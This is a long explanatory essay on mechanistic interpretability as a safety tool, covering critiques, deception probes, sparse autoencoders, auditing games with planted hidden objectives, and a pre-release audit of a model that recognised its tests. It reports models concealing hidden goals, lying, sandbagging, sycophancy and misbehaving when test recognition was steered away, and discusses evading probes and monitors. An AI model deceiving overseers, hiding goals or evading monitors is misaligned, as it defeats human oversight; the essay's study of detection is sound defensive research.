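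None of the 19 entries on the list is about discrimination or about giving people reasons for decisions that affect them, even though people had spent years arguing about COMPAS and the GDPR. Critics soon challenged the list, and *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* rejected most of it.

### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

A small group of people took this work from one company to the next. Olah helped create DeepDream, a well-known way of visualising networks, at Google, then led a team called Clarity at OpenAI. He left with Dario Amodei and others to start Anthropic, which the podcast 80,000 Hours described as a new $100 million research company. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the founders made interpretability central to the company from the start and shifted their research from images to language.

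In 2021 researchers found some simple mechanisms in small language models. Given the sequence "ABABA", for example, one mechanism locates the earlier As and predicts B, the letter that followed them. But Amodei recalls that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Superposition was a much bigger obstacle in language models than it had been in image classifiers.

People joined the field from outside the usual academic routes. Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic, and by his 2023 appearance on the podcast AXRP he was doing independent research and writing materials for newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that from 2021 the MATS training programme brought in many people with no background in machine learning. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, gave millions of dollars in grants.

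The new researchers also published in different places. Machine-learning researchers usually built careers on papers that beat the previous best score on a benchmark. According to Hubinger's post, Olah founded *Distill*, an online journal of visualisations and clear explanations, so that people could get academic credit for understanding models. Much of the discussion took place on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where Hubinger also posted a summary of *Zoom In*.

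Anthropic made the argument from hidden goals part of its public strategy in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and compares its goal to a code review, in which programmers read a program to check that it is safe. Anthropic expected its other methods to produce models that pass even very hard tests. It said such models might be safe or might only be pretending to be, and that telling the difference seemed "nearly impossible" without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it. Hubinger had excluded deceptive models from interpretability's main benefit in 2019, but Anthropic now considered recognising them one of the most valuable things the research could achieve.

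Two months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argued that ordinary testing couldn't support the claims needed for safety. Researchers usually measure a model's average performance over some set of cases, but people want to know that it will never deliberately lie to them. He hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day let researchers check something like "all model behavior", though he thought this could easily fail.

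In the same note, he also wrote that neural networks contain something beautiful that would be worth studying even if safety were less urgent. In 2019, he had said he was probably driven more by aesthetics than by optimism.

### One field or two?

Language processing researchers had been looking inside networks for years before Anthropic did. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe work from 2016 onwards that used probes to find grammatical information in activations, or linked individual neurons to sentiment and syntax. Researchers in the field started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main language processing conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

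Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, but when his group turned to language, it entered a field that already had similar goals and methods. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many researchers already in the field didn't know the new community existed, and some who came across its papers complained that it was rediscovering their results. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

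Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, so they may notice what the newcomers borrowed more readily than what they discovered. But they credit the newcomers with much of interpretability's popularity, and they give persuasive evidence that the division was largely social. They found that "mechanistic" can mean four things: research that identifies causes inside a network, any research that looks inside a network, work by people from the safety community, or interpretability research in general. Nanda wrote in his guide to the field that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste. By 2024 many of the older researchers were using the label too, partly because students and funders liked it.

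Publication counts suggest that the older kind of interpretability kept growing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found "interpretable machine learning" in 4 works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. It found "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" in only 23 works from 2024. These figures understate the newer work, because the database excludes blogs and forums and some researchers do similar work without using the name. Older interpretability was also spreading outside computer science, where its biggest bursts of growth came in 2016, 2018 and 2021, according to *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023).

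AI research as a whole also grew, but more slowly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 2,445 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, about eight times as many. By 2025 the newer field had spread well beyond Anthropic. Sharkey and colleagues came from companies, non-profits and universities, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

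So a second field grew beside the first, and interpretability research as a whole didn't change its purpose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) say the newer field stands out for its strong interest in safety and its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. The two fields were never fully separate. Martin Wattenberg helped write both the paper on BERT's misleading neurons and Sharkey's survey. Amodei's essay is mainly about the dangers of powerful AI, but it also mentions that lenders can't use some models to assess mortgages because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

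## 2022–2025: safety researchers dispute the new case

Hinton and LeCun had doubted that people need to understand a model that works well. The next critics mostly shared Nanda's and Olah's fear that a dangerous model could pass every behavioural test. But they doubted that interpretability would catch such a model, and some thought the research could do harm.

### Is there an easier way?

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, criticised Nanda's list of reasons for interpretability in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*. He wrote that whatever you want to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He said he had preferred to make claims that were too strong so that readers could dispute them.

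One hope on the list was that studying today's models would help people predict future ones. Nanda's example was the induction head, a mechanism that predicts B after "ABABA" and that language models acquire suddenly during training. Segerie replied that researchers could see the sudden improvement without looking inside the model. They asked a model to copy random strings at different stages of training, and at some point it began to succeed. Interpretability added only that induction heads appeared at the same time.

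Nanda had also suggested looking for signs of deception in random parts of a model, but Segerie couldn't see how this would work. In one of the field's best-known studies, researchers had worked out how a small language model chooses "Mary" over "John" as the next word in certain sentences. The explanation was complicated, covered a single word and had nothing to do with deception. Segerie also cited Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two would help against deceptive models, and Segerie put the field at level two.

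Researchers who hope to find bad aims by reading activations might also find nothing, even in a dangerous model, because activations show only what a model is computing at the moment. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory-cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do if it finds itself in a jungle. A model that would seize power if it got the chance may likewise not think about doing so until the chance comes. Its weights would still determine what it does then, but they are much harder to read than activations.

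Segerie preferred to monitor what models write. He thought the first AI able to plan a catastrophe would have to write out some of its reasoning, which people or other AI systems could check. He also suggested testing models for inconsistent answers, building small deceptive models to study, and passing regulations that keep AI systems reasoning in plain English.

This is a good argument for reading a model's chain of thought while it is informative, but it may not stay informative. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have repeatedly and accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training, and that models are getting better at working without one.

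Segerie didn't want interpretability research to stop, but he thought it attracted too many newcomers. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were about interpretability.

### Tools that nobody had compared

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, complained in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence that interpretability researchers seldom compared their tools with simpler ways of doing the same job. He discussed the series on AXRP in May 2023. He wasn't against looking inside models, and he later led the paper arguing that auditors need white-box access.

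Casper thought researchers tended to show their best-looking examples, study very easy tasks and rely on people to guess how each mechanism worked, which would take far too long for a large model. Olah's team, for instance, had generated images that strongly activate a neuron. Other researchers found that people predicted a neuron's response better from ordinary photographs that activated it than from the generated images.

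He wanted researchers to show that a tool lets people do at least one of three things:

- predict how a model will handle new inputs
- change its behaviour by editing it
- replace it with a simpler program that does the same job

Casper also helped build a benchmark in which researchers hide a backdoor in a network and see which tools help people find it. Because the researchers planted the backdoor, they know the right answer. He thought that finding a backdoor was technically much like finding deception, since in both cases the bad behaviour appears only in circumstances that testers are unlikely to try.

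One reader defended the generated images, arguing that photographs that activate a neuron may have several things in common and a generated image can show which of them matters. Casper accepted this but still wanted a test on a real task. He also accepted that exploratory work was worth doing and that the most careful studies left little doubt about how the small networks they examined worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim had similarly asked for evidence in 2017, so the newer field had the same weakness as the older one, as well as some of the same methods.

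### A terabyte in a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been pointing out limits of interpretability for years. In 2025 he and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. In their view, researchers shouldn't expect to understand a model by following its neurons, just as meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule.

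They also argued that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind is unlikely to capture everything a leading model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation takes up about a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If the explanation were complete, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Rudin had similarly argued that a perfect explanation of a black box would make the black box unnecessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott added that a short explanation will tend to leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

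The critics thought the field's record supported them. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and wanted funders to spend less on it.

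*The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related point that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behavior may be to run it in its exact environment. Even if that is true, it is little help in predicting what the agent would do with a chance to seize power.

In August 2025, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answered objections of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He pointed out that biologists study systems nobody designed and aren't discouraged. Neural networks should be easier to study, because people built them and can rerun them exactly.

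The argument about size is also weaker than it looks, because people rarely need to explain a whole model. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray network relies on the word "portable" needs only a one-sentence answer. But the argument does count against Olah's hope of listing all of a model's features and showing that the model will never deliberately lie.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still supported work on models' internals, but they recommended representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the computation that produces them. Hendrycks and his colleagues had used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. So the dispute was partly about which white-box methods to use. Probes and steering vectors are closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted than to what Olah wanted.

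### Could understanding make AI more dangerous?

Segerie also feared that interpretability would help companies build powerful AI sooner. He quoted Nate Soares, another safety researcher, who encouraged people to "keep their research closed" if their findings could greatly advance AI's abilities. Segerie said the discovery of induction heads had already led to better model designs. Researchers had also made models faster with a method much like the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. If the answer is already clear there, the model can skip the remaining layers.

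Segerie argued that the same research could be both useless and dangerous because developers have clear measures of a model's capability but not of its safety, so any new insight is easier to use for making models more capable.

Potts counts the same designs based on induction heads as a success. He also cites a 2013 study in which researchers worked out which parts of an image mattered to a classifier and used the findings to build a better one. He wants more such improvements, partly because they would win over sceptics. Whether these improvements count for or against interpretability depends on whether you want AI to advance faster, and experiments on interpretability can't settle that question.

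The size of the effect is also unclear. Some of the sceptics Potts was answering said that interpretability had played no prominent part in AI's progress. If they are right, it can't have sped up that progress much. Potts disagreed, but he counted even informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. On that definition, almost any improvement to a model can be credited to the field.

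Potts conceded much more about safety, writing that he still had no success story to point to. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for sycophancy or used one to fix the problem.

He also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for the day when such tests stopped working. He thought that day was inevitable. In effect, he was defending the research as a long-term investment while accepting most of what Segerie and Casper had said about its results so far.

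### An MRI for AI

Amodei was much more hopeful in his April 2025 essay. He argued that many of AI's risks come from its opacity. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and they need trial and error to find the prompts that get dangerous information out of it. Opacity also makes it hard to settle whether the danger is real, since nobody can catch a model thinking about power. He compared judging a model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer might be informative but you shouldn't rely on it.

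Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might not be ready in time. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

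He was optimistic partly because of recent work on tracing circuits and an exercise in which teams, some using interpretability tools, found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model. He also reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its models, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He didn't want governments to require scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He supported American export controls on chips, partly to secure a lead of a year or two over China that would give interpretability time to mature.

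Nanda replied that spring. He was now at Google DeepMind, where his colleagues had recently given sparse autoencoders lower priority. He disputed a common argument, which he had once believed, that only interpretability can reliably expose a deceptive AI because the AI can fake its behaviour but not its thoughts. He said interpretability couldn't reliably expose deception either, because researchers' tools introduce errors, superposition mixes concepts together, and finding no sign of deception doesn't prove that there is none. He also asked whether people would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed deception.

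One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda doubted that current methods gave that kind of understanding, since a feature may not mean quite what researchers think it means. Another reader liked the idea in principle but said that existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of what even tiny parts of a model do.

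Behavioural testing has one advantage over interpretability when neither finds a problem. If a model can't tell that it is being tested, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate based on the number of tests it has passed without a failure. Nobody has a comparable formula for a search of a network's internals that finds nothing.

Nanda also thought people underestimated what they could learn about a model without reading its activations. Researchers can edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have decided it isn't being tested, then see how it behaves. They can also question many copies separately and compare the answers, or give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Nanda didn't expect either these methods or interpretability to be highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, and suggested combining them.

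Combining methods helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of deceptive acts and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. If the probe misses everything that the monitor misses, together they still miss 20%.

Nanda later corrected his post. He had written it to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but when he reread Amodei's essay, he found that it didn't explicitly make that claim. He apologised and changed the framing, but stood by the argument. Anthropic had, however, come close to making the claim in 2023.

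### A probe for deception

A new deception detector from Apollo Research did not change Nanda's view. When a reader asked about it, he said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar kinds of cases in new generations of models.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published the detector in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how it works:

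1. Tell a language model to pretend to be an honest person, and feed it a simple factual statement as if it were the model's own answer.
2. Do the same after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations at each word, stopping before the end of the statement. At "The blue whale is the…", nothing yet shows whether the statement will be true.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received.

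The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where w·x is the sum of the activations x, each multiplied by a learned weight, and b is a constant. If w·x + b is 0, the probe gives a 50% chance that the model is being deceptive, and if it is 2, about 88%. Because the words are the same under both instructions, the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed inside the model.

Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested the probe on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probe's AUC was above 0.96. The team set a cut-off that should produce false alarms on 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report that the original paper gave a recall (the share of deceptive answers caught) of at least 96% at that cut-off. When they repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that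 set the cut-off. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%.

A probe with a high AUC can still have low recall at a strict cut-off. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at a 1% rate.

The original probe also did badly on other kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues retrained it on a smaller model and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUC was 0.69. On one dataset, in which models had an incentive to lie about facts they knew, it scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Training it with instructions about lying under pressure raised that score to 0.70. Other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly detect invention in general.

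### What counts as a known lie?

To measure a deception detector's recall, researchers need examples known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough good ones. A detector for dangerous AI has to recognise strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. The paper describes three ways in which behaviour that looks like strategic deception can be something else.

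Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex, the way an opossum plays dead without planning to fool predators. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for writing summaries of loan applications that favoured certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons or may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. The discrimination against applicants is the same either way, but someone testing a deception detector needs to know which explanation is right.

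The model may also be playing a role. In the insider-trading test, it plays a trading bot called Alpha, and its "manager" asks whether it had inside information. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard being questioned by the President about a security breach, and it began its reply with "I snap to attention", as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

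Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so even when questioned, which wasn't lying if it believed the claim.

Cooney and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by training 13 models to hold beliefs they would deny. One believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine French grammar when translating for her, but when she asked, it said it didn't know her gender, although its chain of thought showed that it did. The researchers scored detectors by averaging the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. Two earlier detectors, including Apollo's probe, scored 0.50 and 0.52, and a new probe scored 0.65. An AI that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning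 revealed their beliefs.

More varied training data has since helped a great deal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents secretly carrying out a second task. At a 1% false alarm rate, their best probe for one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probes also worked on most of the models the team tested from Cooney's study. But a simpler method did about as well on those models. The team asked the model whether the answer was truthful and measured how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no".

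One of their results resembles Hubinger's cleaning robot example. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it serves free users. If so, a developer who questioned it only in that role could wrongly conclude that it has no such goal.

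### A hundred lies in ten million conversations

Even a detector as good as Apollo's first seemed to be would have trouble with rare deception. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations and is deceptive in 100 of them. A probe with 95% recall catches 95. If it also raises false alarms on 1% of the other 9,999,900, that makes about 100,000. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.095%

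or fewer than one in a thousand. Counting the alarms wouldn't show that anything was wrong either. If conversations are independent, the number of false alarms will typically vary by about 300 from one batch of 10 million to the next, which is more than the 95 real ones add.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. Developers have enough ordinary conversations to check whether a probe meets this rate. By the rule of three, they would need a little over 300,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. Recall is harder to check because it requires known cases of deception. A capable enough model might also learn to evade the probe.

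A second check can make the number of alarms manageable. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes running a probe that needs little compute on every conversation and sending the uncertain ones to a larger model or a person. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some compute but doesn't affect the user. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested such a system at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

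Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real cases that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms:

| | Deceptive conversations | Honest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| The probe raises an alarm | 95 | 99,999 |
| The second check agrees | about 86 | about 1,000 |

At ten minutes per case, a person would need almost 17,000 hours to review all of the probe's alarms, and about 180 hours to review those that remain after the second check.

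But this assumes that the second check rarely repeats the probe's mistakes. If it also flags fiction as deception, many more false alarms will survive. It also can't recover the five cases the probe missed. The main reason to use a probe is that a deceptive conversation may look innocent to anyone who reads it, so a second check that only reads the conversation will tend to dismiss those cases. A second check that looks for new evidence would work better. For example, if a coding assistant says its program passed every test, the second check could run the tests again.

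## 2025: interpretability tools tested on planted and real faults

Researchers can train a probe only for a property they have already thought of and have labelled examples of. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal which concepts a model uses without anyone specifying them in advance. In 2025, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried the method on a fault that colleagues had planted, on an ordinary detection task, and on a model that Anthropic was about to release.

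### More concepts than neurons

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. It helps to think of a network's activations as a point in space and of each feature as a direction. With two neurons the space is a flat plane, which has room for three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), car = (−0.5, −0.87)

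You can measure how strongly the activations represent a concept by multiplying them by the concept's direction, number by number, and adding up the results. A picture of a cat produces (1, 0), which scores 1 for cat and −0.5 for dog and car. If negative scores count as zero, only the cat is left. A picture of a cat and a dog produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and −1 for car, so the right concepts are left at half strength. But if all three appear, their directions add up to (0, 0), and the network represents none of them.

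In general, if the activations x are a sum of directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, the score for concept j is

x·dⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(dᵢ·dⱼ), summing over every other concept i

The second term is interference. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 perpendicular directions, which don't interfere, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. For two random directions, dᵢ·dⱼ is typically about 0.03. If ten concepts are active at full strength, the interference with each is about 0.1. If 1,000 are active, it is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language because any one sentence involves a small fraction of the concepts a model represents.

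### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of another model's activations. It computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f gives the strength of each feature and is usually much longer than x. W and b determine when each feature switches on. Each column of V is one feature's direction, so x′ is an attempt to rebuild x by adding up the directions of the active features and a constant, c. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

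‖x − x′‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead.

The penalty pushes the features towards concepts. Suppose one autoencoder has the three directions above, and another has right, left, up and down. Both can rebuild a picture of a dog perfectly. The first uses one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The second uses 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37λ, so training favours the first.

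The example also shows why a small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. The second autoencoder rebuilds every point on the plane perfectly, though only one of its directions, "right", matches a concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested real autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The method may work better on language models than on this artificial data, but that is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

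Researchers must also work out what each feature means. They usually read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model read them. This method led people to think that BERT's neuron 221 responded to song titles.

### The auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team had played with image classifiers. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a separate model that rates answers during training, by exploiting its supposed biases.

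Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how they planted the same objective in another model, Llama 3.3, following the same three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left five biases out of this stage.
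3. They trained it to conceal what it was doing when questioned.

The model also exploited the five omitted biases, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

In the original game, three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model queries, and failed. It's tempting to credit the tools for looking inside, but the teams' access makes that impossible to establish:

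| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With access to the internals | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| Queries only | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

The training data included documents that spelled out the biases, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching them. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks's team had also trained its sparse autoencoder on the planted documents, which made the autoencoder more likely to have features for their contents. A developer auditing its own model will usually have the training data but can't count on finding documents that describe the fault.

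Anthropic's later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* supplied some of the missing evidence by having AI agents play the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and combining many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

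Sheshadri's team tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained without the planted documents. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending a film. This is encouraging, but the feature also responded to chemistry, and the researchers, who already knew the answer, weren't sure it would have helped anyone who didn't.

The best evidence that auditors can work without the training data came in 2026, from a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a model describes activations in words and another rebuilds the activations from the description. The researchers trained both copies to reduce the reconstruction error. AI agents with this tool could find the root cause of the behaviour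 planted in a model, even when neither they nor the tool had seen that model's training data. The descriptions sometimes include false details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the researchers look for themes that recur in the descriptions from one word to the next.

### Fifty-six more planted faults

All of this work concerned one planted objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

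| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many varieties | 58.0% |
| Attempts to make the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| A steering vector meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none used the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. But these models were the easiest to audit by almost any method, and the model in Marks's game had also learned from documents. The game may therefore have made interpretability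 look more useful than it would be on a fault that arose in another way.

Part of the problem was the agent, which sometimes ignored useful evidence or couldn't separate it from noise, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. The benchmark also favours behavioural testing, because the researchers could confirm that they had planted a behaviour only by seeing it in the model's answers. People most want to look inside models like the deceptive one that Hubinger and colleagues imagined in 2019, which wouldn't show its behaviour in its answers until it was too late.

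### Simple probes do better

Also in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than ordinary probes. The team had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether the effort was worthwhile. The researchers reasoned that a method that might one day reveal deception should already let people do something useful that they couldn't easily do otherwise.

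The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts were harmful requests disguised with added text designed to get round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but only asked how many words a dangerous-sounding passage contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new disguises.

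The team compared an ordinary probe, which can use every number in the activations, with probes that could use only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar prompts and the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar ones, since a classifier restricted to a few clear concepts should have less chance to learn accidental clues.

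The ordinary probe did best on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with AUCs of 1.0 and about 0.999. No single feature could properly separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations x′ instead of the originals. Its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder had discarded some information the probe needed. Another possible cause of the original problem is that "harmful intent" depends partly on what the labellers consider harmful, and may not correspond to any small set of concepts inside the model.

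The features did help the team find a fault in its own data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe's success was partly due to the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such problems about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison.

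Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that sparse autoencoders are weak for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones. This fits most of the evidence. A developer who wants to block harmful requests can label some and train a probe, but one who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has nothing to label. Deception falls between these cases, because people know the concept but have few examples they can be sure of.

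DeepMind's team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool but thought the field had invested too much in them.

### A model that recognised its tests

In September 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a leading language model, as far as the company knew.

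One of its tests consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. In one, the model worked for a company, had been sharing the company's secrets, and could delete the evidence while nobody was keeping a log. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80 it said that the scenario looked like a test. It might have believed that the others were real, but there were fewer than 20 of them, and by the rule of three, 20 scenarios without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 15%. It might also have recognised some of those as tests without saying so.

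Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. The feature that had grown most active on these scenarios responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests by steering. One way to make a steering vector is to run the model on two short texts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtract the final activations:

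v = x(fictional) − x(real)

While the model works through a test, the researchers replace its activations x at every word with

x − αv

where α sets the strength. If the two texts produce (3, 1) and (1, 1), v is (2, 0). With α = 1, activations of (2.5, 4) become (0.5, 4), which lowers the number that distinguishes fiction from reality and leaves the other alone. If α is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model produces nonsense.

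The team tried four vectors made from pairs of texts like these and ten features from the sparse autoencoder. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. As a control, the team subtracted ten random features the same size as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests by less and never led to misbehaviour, so the chosen features weren't just damaging the model. The control is less convincing for the vectors made from pairs of texts, because the team didn't adjust those to the same size.

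The effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, highest rate with steering | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
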